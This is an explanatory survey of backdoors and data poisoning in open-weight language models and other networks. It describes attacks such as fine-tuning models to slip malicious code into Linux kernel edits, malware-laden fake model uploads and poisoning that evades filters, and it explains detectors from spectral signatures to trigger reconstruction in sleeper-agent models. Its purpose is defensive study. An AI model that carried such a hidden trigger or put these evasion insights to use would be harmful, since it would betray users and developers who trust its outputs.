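Making a backdoor can be quick. The edit to Phi-2 in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* took 332 seconds, but it only made the model produce a marker word. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a more realistic payload. One person working for AISLE used LoRA to fine-tune five open models to insert malicious code when asked to change a file in the Linux kernel. All the models' outputs for such requests contained the code, and the models behaved normally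 on every other task in the test. Training each model took one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours.

The best-known demonstration of 2026 is by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, citing The Register, reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make an open model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were reportedly easier to compromise.

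Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*, an Italian account of the same experiment, quotes Paxton-Fear as calling the result "a proper backdoor". But neither report describes a trigger, and a model that always wrote insecure code would not have a backdoor in the sense used here. Digital Trends gives no attack success rate or clean accuracy. The demonstration is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning takes few resources, but weaker evidence that ten examples can plant a well-hidden backdoor.

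None of these figures includes the work of persuading people to use the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compares its 332 seconds with the 2024 attack on xz-utils, a widely used compression library, in which the attacker spent about two years winning the maintainers' trust. The comparison leaves out the time needed to get a model adopted, which could also be long if the attacker wants to control a trusted account.

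A new account can sometimes attract users by offering something the original developer won't. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their weights have been altered so that they hardly ever refuse requests. Most are uploaded by individuals, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a user who finds a difference learns nothing about whether the publisher also added a backdoor.

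A publisher can help by distributing the weights that LoRA added, called an adapter, as a separate file that users can inspect or leave out. Once the publisher merges the adapter into the main weights, users have no separate part to remove.

### Malicious code in model files

A model on a hub often comes with ordinary software, such as a script that loads it. Files in some formats can also run commands when a program opens them. An attacker can put malware in the software or the file without changing the weights.

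The Next Web (2026) reported in May that attackers had placed hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a repository of add-on skills for AI agents. The entries stole credentials, opened backdoors or used people's agents to mine cryptocurrency. In reports like this, "backdoor" usually means hidden access to a computer, not a behaviour stored in a neural network.

According to Hive Security, a fake copy of an OpenAI release appeared on Hugging Face on 7 May 2026 with the original description copied word for word. Its download count passed 244,000 within 18 hours. The harm came from a loading script that fetched and ran a program to steal passwords and other data on Windows. Hive Security does not know how many people ran the script, so the number of victims is unknown.

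Malicious code distributed with a model and backdoored weights call for different defences. The code does its damage on the user's computer as soon as it runs, even if nobody prompts the model. A code reviewer or malware scanner can find it, and a user can refuse to run any code that comes with a model. Backdoored weights are only numbers, and they do harm through the model's output if a person trusts it or an agent acts on it. An agent without permission to run commands cannot carry out a malicious one.

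Deleting the script therefore doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, warn that code review, automated code analysis and lists of software components reveal almost nothing about such a backdoor. They work for Trend Micro, which sells security products, but their point follows from how these methods work, since none of them tests what the weights make the model do. An attacker can also combine the two attacks, for instance if code that comes with a model changes how the user's own fine-tuning works.

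### Changing a model that is already in use

Someone with write access to a company's servers, such as an administrator or an outsider with a stolen password, can replace the weights of a model that customers already trust. They can copy the model, plant and test the backdoor elsewhere, and then swap the files. Unlike a publisher on a hub, they know exactly how the service will run the model, so they can fit the payload to its format. The backdoor reaches only that service's users, who may number in the millions.

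Fewer attackers have access to hardware. They have to make the chip, as in HAMLOCK, or get software running on the victim's machine to flip bits in its memory. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that models need integrity protection from development through deployment, because even an accidental change at any stage can produce behaviour like a backdoor.

### Evidence from outside experiments

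To check whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had new owners and served different images. In CC3M they found one, which belonged to a speculator and served an advert. In LAION-400M, 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image within about five months, so they could inspect only a sample, in which nothing appeared malicious. The search covered two datasets and ended in 2022.

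There is better evidence that people try to influence models through public web pages. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and researchers at the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to it. This is a real attempt at poisoning, but it has no known trigger. The chatbots' citations don't show that the pages changed any model's weights, because many chatbots search the web while they answer.

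Malware has also been found on model hubs, but the reports of it do not establish that anyone has distributed a model with a triggered behaviour in its weights. In the Phi-2 and AISLE experiments, researchers made the backdoored models themselves. These accounts include no confirmed criminal case, but that is weak evidence of safety, because users of a model with a well-made backdoor have little reason to look for one.

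### What a hash or signature establishes

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. The signer uses a secret key to create the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Suppose a developer signs a model, and an attacker later replaces the file on the download site. A user who checks the new file will find that the signature doesn't match it. But if the attacker had poisoned the training data instead, the developer would have signed a model that already had the backdoor, and the check would pass.

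| Attack | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Replacing an image after the maintainer hashed it | Yes |
| Poisoning a page before the maintainer collected it | No |
| Replacing a signed model file | Yes |
| Uploading a backdoored model with the attacker's own signature | No |
| Editing the weights before the developer signs them | No |
| Flipping bits in memory after the check | No |

The user also has to get the hash or public key from somewhere the attacker cannot change. If the hash is on the same page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A signature avoids this problem only if the signing key stays secret and the user knows whose signature to expect. A user who doesn't know this could accept a lookalike model that an attacker signed with their own key, because that signature is also valid.

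Models can be signed, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* mentions Sigstore, a public signing system, and signed changes to repositories. It treats signing as separate from the question of how a model behaves. Signing is still worthwhile because it rules out changes by anyone who had access to the file only after it was signed.

### Lineage and training records

A lineage record lists the models and datasets used to build a model. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, good records would show which fine-tuned versions may have inherited it. A user can also look up which original to compare a modified model with. But a record is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, because a publisher who hides a backdoor can also leave the poisoned dataset off the list.

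*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's claims about what data a model was trained on. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor checks whether that data could have produced those weights.

Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result. This final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item would give a completely different order, which makes it very hard to later invent a false dataset that fits the saved weights.

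The auditor next tests whether the model has seen the data. For an item d and saved weights W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

If the average held-out loss is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, M is 0.15. They found M tends to jump just after the model trains on an item and then slowly falls. An auditor can look for that jump at the point where the developer claims to have used the item. If something looks wrong, the auditor can retrain a short segment from one saved copy of the model and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

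Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retrained segments. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, the tests detected both invented sets of saved weights and records that joined two separate training runs.

Secretly added data was harder to find because the auditor cannot measure M for items that the developer never disclosed. Choi and colleagues added undisclosed computer code equal to 5% of one segment, which had about 490 million tokens. The weights moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. But that addition was about 25 million tokens, about 60 times as many as the 420,000 in the 250 documents from the pretraining experiments. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted through a small amount of extra data or small changes to the weights.

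A developer who discloses a poisoned dataset would also pass, since the record would be accurate. The auditor would at least have the dataset and could search it for poisoned examples. The method requires access to confidential data and weights. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, so part of a modern language model's post-training would remain unchecked.

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies issued an information sheet on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and companies to verify where data comes from as they collect it, and to run quality controls. Checking provenance at that stage could reveal that a domain has a new owner or that an unknown account supplied a batch of examples, but it would not reveal poison from a contractor the client already trusts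 or an edit to the weights after training.

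## What can be detected in the training data?

A developer who searches training data for poison has to assume something about how poison differs from clean data. Two early methods assume that a network trained on the data represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones.

### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on photographs of planes and labels them "bird". The class "bird" then contains real birds and marked planes. A network trained on this data calls both of them birds, but its answer for the planes depends on the mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that training amplifies this signal in the network's later layers, and they used it to find the planes:

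1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the representation r_i of each, meaning its outputs at one of the later layers.
3. Subtract the class's average representation r̄ from each r_i.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table that holds them.
5. Give each image the score τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
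6. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Imagine 1,000 images with the label "bird", of which 50 are marked planes. The birds differ most in whether they are perched or flying, and their variance in that direction is 3. Along the trigger's direction, both groups have a variance of 1, but the average plane is 12 units away from the average bird. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of

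ε(1 − ε) · d² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² ≈ 6.8

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and d is the distance between the averages. The total along the trigger's direction is 7.8, which is more than 3, so v points along the trigger. The planes then have an average score of about 131, and the birds about 1.4.

If planes made up only 0.1% of the class, they would add a variance of 0.14. The direction v would then run from perched birds to flying ones, and the filter would delete the birds in the most unusual poses.

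Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class. The triggers were single pixels and small X or L shapes. These are some of the results:

| Target label | Poisoned images added | ASR before | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
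| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Cat | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

A network trained without poisoned data made almost as many of the same mistakes, so the 8.3% in the last row does not indicate a surviving backdoor. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

The filter missed most poison where the backdoor was weakest. This is expected, since the two groups separate only to the extent that the network has learned the trigger. The 57 poisoned images left in the first row were too few to bring the backdoor back. When Tran and colleagues ran the same calculation on the raw pixels, it did not find the poison.

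The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images per class, so at least 125 of them are clean even in the poisoned class. Across ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, or about 7.5% of the dataset.

### When the poisoned group does not stand out

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

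d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. When 5% of a class is poisoned, d must be at least 11 standard deviations. When one example in a million is poisoned, it must be about 2,450. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the filter can work at smaller distances, as it does in the example with the birds. But the formula shows why a result for 250 images in a class of about 5,000 says little about 250 documents in a web-scale corpus.

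Poisoning a small share of the training data can produce a strong backdoor. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies spectral signature detection to models of computer code, every attack reached a 100% attack success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

An attacker can also reduce the distance d. The poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) have correct labels and no visible trigger, and the network represents them much like other images of the target class. The researchers tested the spectral filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They specified which class was poisoned and let the filter remove 135 images. It removed none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for the pair where it did best.

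SPECTRE, a later method, makes the poisoned group easier to see by estimating the normal variation of the clean data more carefully. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on poisoned synthetic datasets, which were small summaries of larger ones. SPECTRE worked on some datasets and failed on others, including CIFAR-10.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) record the last hidden layer's outputs for each training example, compress them to ten numbers, and use clustering to split each class into two groups.

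The clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a second test. In the most reliable one, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and then uses it to classify that group. If the group consists of stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit", the new network tends to classify them as stop signs because it never learned to link the sticker with speed limits. If the group consists of real speed-limit signs, the network usually still recognises them. For the six individual digits on which Chen and colleagues reported this test, the new network assigned between 90% and 98% of the poisoned group to its original class.

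The method separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images instead was only 58.6% accurate. But poisoned examples made up at least about a tenth of the target class in these tests, far more than an attacker would need in a large corpus.

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method without controlling the training, but they called for more work. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) later presented poisoned data that evades it without such control, by suppressing the separation between clean and poisoned examples that both clustering and spectral signatures need. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate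 the two groups well even when the poison isn't designed to suppress the separation.

### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without detecting them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions on every input by vote. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding other examples cannot move it.

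One added example enters one part and can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 for "stop sign". Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so ten changed votes produce a tie at 25 to 25. In general, the result is safe against

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two classes. If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the answer here is nine instead of ten. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another.

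This guarantee, called a certificate, holds however the attacker designs the poison and requires no assumption about what a trigger looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger alone cannot fool classifiers trained on clean data. If a sign with a sticker gets 35 votes to 15, classifiers trained without the attacker's nine examples would have given the same answer.

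The certificate comes at a cost in accuracy, because each classifier sees only a fraction of the data:

| Dataset | Classifiers | Changes withstood for half of the test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

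On CIFAR-10, the best certificate covers nine added images, while Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack began to work with 75. Using more classifiers made the certificate smaller, because classifiers trained on 200 images each disagree too often to produce a large majority. The ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were more than 92% accurate.

Certificates are larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 false labels, with a clean accuracy of 89%.

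Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is impractical for pretraining a language model. Even a unanimous vote of k models withstands at most k/2 changes, so protection against 250 poisoned documents needs at least 500 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. Answering a question would require running all 500 models, and they would have to vote on each token because they would hardly ever write the same paragraph.

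A much better certificate may not exist. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the individual models need as little data as possible to learn.

### Filtering a web-scale corpus

Developers already filter web text for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Graf and colleagues measured how many pages with poisoned comments passed the filters for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters.

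The filters would have removed most of the deleted pages even with their original comments. When the researchers left those comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, and they did not consider the difference significant. The filters assessed whole pages, and the comment was a small part of each. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because two different pages that share a comment are not duplicates.

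A developer could instead look for the trigger. In a text classifier's training data, a word that nearly always appears with one label is suspicious, but *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this test needs labels, which pretraining text lacks. Searching for odd strings that recur across unrelated documents doesn't require labels, but it would also turn up usernames, error codes, part numbers and legal notices.

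Consider a hypothetical corpus of 300 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. It flags

0.90 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents

0.001 × 299,999,750 ≈ 300,000 clean documents

so only about one flagged document in 1,300 is poisoned. At a minute each, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, and a reader would not necessarily recognise the poison.

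The developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. This would do little harm if the false alarms were random. But if they were concentrated in source code, chemistry or a language with little text online, the model would lose much of what it could learn about that subject.

Deletion would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. But an attacker who expects this filter can publish ten times as many documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that 250 documents require comments on about 190,000 pages, so an attacker facing the filter would need about 1.9 million. An attacker who can test the poison against the filter beforehand may need far fewer.

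Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because a small amount is enough to implant a backdoor, and that poison written as ordinary prose has few detectable signs. Seddik and Seddik warn that audits based on linear models underestimate how easily a network can learn faint triggers.

Developers can also use less text from sources that anyone can write to. If a developer samples anonymous web pages at half the usual rate, about 125 of 250 poisoned pages reach training. Adding more trusted text would help less if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Training several times on a trusted source can increase the risk, because any poison in that source is also repeated.

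### A dataset with no clean majority

Post-training datasets are small enough for a language model to read every example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking every example is enough to remove the effect of poisoned data. They instructed one model to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary prompts briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable liking for it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject. When asked to name a favourite in the relevant category, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time after training on the pro-Reagan data, and never after training on clean data. For Catholicism, the figure was only 12%.

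None of the 11 defences tested stopped the attack consistently, though one was a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. This was true even when the model screening the examples had a full description of the attack, including its subject, and when a model rewrote every answer. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE also failed. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison correctly identified data as clean or as one of four kinds of poison only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The screening model and a check of word frequencies did stop more conventional poison, so bad test setup alone does not explain the failures.

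Most of these experiments planted a general preference rather than a backdoor. But Draganov and colleagues also planted preferences that appeared only after a password, and the strictest filters failed to prevent those too.

By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned. This may partly explain why the spectral and clustering methods failed, since they look for a minority that differs from the rest. The attack's success also depended on the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The results are therefore more of a warning about a contractor who supplies a whole dataset than about someone who slips a few hundred pages into a web crawl.

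### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. A common method, the influence function, estimates how the loss on a test input would change if training gave one example more weight:

influence = −g_testᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_train

The two g terms are the gradients of the loss on the test input and on the training example, and H describes how the gradients change with the weights. A developer can rank the training examples by influence and inspect the highest-ranked ones.

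*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence calculations to find poisoned examples in the training data of models that summarise text. It averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, then passes the highest-ranked examples to a second filter based on their meaning. For models with 400 million parameters, calculating influence takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

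Clean test documents work well for finding poison that changes summaries in general, but much less well for finding a backdoor. In the two-feature model, the gradient on the trigger weight b is zero for any photograph without a sticker, so a clean test photograph provides almost no information about which training examples built up b. The developer needs an input that contains the trigger, but usually does not know what the trigger is. Attribution becomes more useful if a user reports a strange output together with the prompt that caused it, though searching the corpus for unusual phrases from that prompt might be quicker.

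*GradSentry* (2026) scores each fine-tuning example by the spectral entropy of its gradient, which measures how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions. It does not need inputs that contain the trigger. The developer still has to choose a cut-off between poisoned and clean scores without knowing which examples are poisoned. A researcher who has that information can easily mark the best cut-off on a chart.

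Influence estimates for large language models are also rough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete picture, and warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred account. A developer who suspects a batch of examples can check more directly by retraining without it, at least for a small model or a short fine-tuning run.

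### Changes made after training

Someone who receives only the finished model cannot do any of this. The auditor in *ToxScreen* (2026), for example, has no clean version of the model for comparison and does not have the training data, which the attacker may have deleted.

Having the training data helps a developer detect only tampering that happened during training. If someone edits the weights afterwards, the dataset doesn't change, so searching it can't reveal the edit. Running the training examples through the altered model would not help much either. The four-pixel implant, for example, stays inactive on almost all clean images, so those images keep the same representations, and spectral or clustering methods find no second group.

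## What can be detected in the finished model?

A company that has only a finished model can search for inputs that make it misbehave, or it can look for something unusual in the weights.

### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that forces a model into one output. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor lets a small change, such as a sticker, make the network classify any photograph as a speed-limit sign, for example. Without a backdoor, the change would have to be much larger, such as painting something like a speed-limit sign over each photograph. The defender therefore looks for the smallest change that moves images from all the other classes into a given class, and repeats the search for every class.

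The change consists of a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The defender keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the m and p that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ·Σm

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Without the second term, the search could cover each image with a picture of a speed-limit sign. The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs up to 300 steps for each class, so a network with 1,000 classes takes 100 times as many steps as one with ten.

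The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the test as

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Medians are useful here because one extreme value hardly affects them.

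Suppose the masks for ten kinds of road sign have sizes 14, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 83. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the index for the smallest mask is 57/(1.4826 × 7) ≈ 5.5. This exceeds the usual threshold of 2, so the defender suspects a backdoor that makes the model predict that mask's class.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation* interprets an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the model has a backdoor. This is too strong, because about 2.3% of values on a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations below the average. Even in a clean network with ten independent classes, the chance that at least one falls that low is about 21%. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold sometimes gave very high false-alarm rates.

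### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

The outlier test fails if the trigger needs a large mask. If the smallest mask in the example had size 58 instead of 14, the index would be 1.25, and the model would pass. A faint pattern blended over the whole photograph could need a mask that large. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 1.32 for a clean one, so any threshold that flagged both backdoored networks would also have flagged the clean one.

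Some triggers don't fit the formula. WaNet, for example, bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) applied the search to each pair of classes separately. With WaNet, the recovered triggers were small for both clean and backdoored pairs. The study's usual cut-off caught every backdoored pair under all the other attacks except one, which gave each class its own false label.

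Neural Cleanse has a similar problem with Gu and colleagues' digit network, where the trigger raised every label by one. No single pattern moves all the digits into one class, so Neural Cleanse has no such shortcut to find. If each image needs its own trigger, as in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a pattern that works on one image fails on others.

Even a simple patch can escape detection. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that gradient descent sometimes settles on a pattern that no small change improves, although a much better one exists. The search can also find a trigger where nobody planted one. In the same study, it returned a pattern for the unpoisoned aeroplane class that looked like an aeroplane and made the network classify almost all images containing it as aeroplanes.

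### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis doesn't require any inputs. A defender can calculate the average, spread and largest values of each layer's weights and compare them with those of clean models. A more elaborate approach is to train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to distinguish the two by their weights.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights in the file but not what the network computes. The classifier should therefore use features that stay the same under such swaps, such as an average or a largest value.

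These methods can work very well on models like the ones they were built for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes several classifiers for LoRA adapters that reached an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of these classifiers needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another study that Khilar cites, the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and the cut-off for one size didn't work for another.

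A simple calculation shows one way in which size can hide a backdoor. Suppose a test uses the average of all the weights in a layer, and an attacker has raised 100 of them by three standard deviations each. The average then moves by

100 × 3 / √N

times its own standard error, where N is the number of weights. For a layer with 10,000 weights, that is 3, which a tester would notice. For a layer with a million, it is 0.3, which is well within ordinary variation. A test for individual outliers could still find changes of that kind if they were large enough, but an attacker can also make smaller changes to more weights.

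### The TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested both approaches for several years. It began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Research teams built detectors, and separate test teams evaluated them in rounds on models the developers had not seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and the programme released sets of reference models. The rounds covered image classifiers, models for sentiment analysis and other text tasks, reinforcement-learning agents and large language models.

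Keeping the test models hidden matters because a detector can learn quirks in how its training models were made. If every backdoored example had slightly lower clean accuracy, for instance, a detector could score well by measuring accuracy. The test teams analysed this kind of overfitting separately.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set, but that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant on large, complex models. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger, though it needs much more computing power.

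Detectors transferred poorly between domains. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting even the same general idea took the teams a lot of work. A detector's good score on sign classifiers therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence that it will work on a language model. The classifiers for adapters had trouble transferring even between two sizes of language model.

Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and too computationally demanding to run, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They therefore don't claim that inversion, which did best, solves the problem for these models.

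### Natural trojans

Networks also learn "natural Trojans" from unpoisoned data, without any attacker, and these complicate detection. TrojAI's test teams looked for them in conventional networks, probed them by adding patches to images, and studied language models separately.

Neural Cleanse cannot always distinguish a natural shortcut from a planted one, since both may produce a small mask. A person can see why the pattern that resembled an aeroplane works, but a patch of texture that happens to predict a class is harder to explain.

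A defender can test the recovered pattern on a trusted network trained for the same task. If many independently trained networks react in the same way, the likely cause is the ordinary training data. If only the suspect model reacts, a planted trigger becomes more likely, though the model may instead have learned an unusual shortcut. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model may not care about the cause, but it matters a great deal to anyone about to accuse the publisher of sabotage.

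### Searching for triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse can search the ten or 1,000 classes of an image classifier one by one. A language model has no such list of outputs, because the payload can be any text. The inputs are also harder to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five tokens, and gradient descent can't change a token gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel.

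According to Khilar, gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, recovered planted triggers with a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

*ToxScreen* tested the search on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The defender knows what kind of payload to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no trusted original. Three methods that used gradients to optimise the prompt never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found generic strings that make the model comply with harmful requests without the trigger. These strings are adversarial examples, not evidence of a backdoor.

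A much simpler method made the planted trigger stand out wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the trigger itself, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate (ASR). But a real defender couldn't include the trigger in advance. Testing all the tokens one at a time is feasible, since 24,000 candidates require only 3.6 million prompts, but testing every pair would require about 86 billion.

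### Microsoft's trigger reconstruction

A defender can get a short list of candidate triggers by extracting training data from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, did this with "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had backdoored. The defender needs only the model files and doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload.

Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed the marker in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens. In tests on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and often included the trigger.

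The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments. It cuts the results from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before ordinary prompts, and checks for three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention.** A language model calculates how much each token draws on each earlier token. In the sleeper agents, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger's, as though the model processed the trigger separately.
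- **Entropy.** The quantity −Σ p·log p measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It falls when the trigger commits the model to a narrow payload.
- **Divergence.** The model's output with the trigger differs from its output without it.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for this, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger is easier to find, though the other models varied in how many of the tokens they needed.

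*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for payloads with a fixed text, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the payload was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. These results are strong evidence that some backdoors in language models can be detected without the training data, despite the pessimistic TrojAI report.

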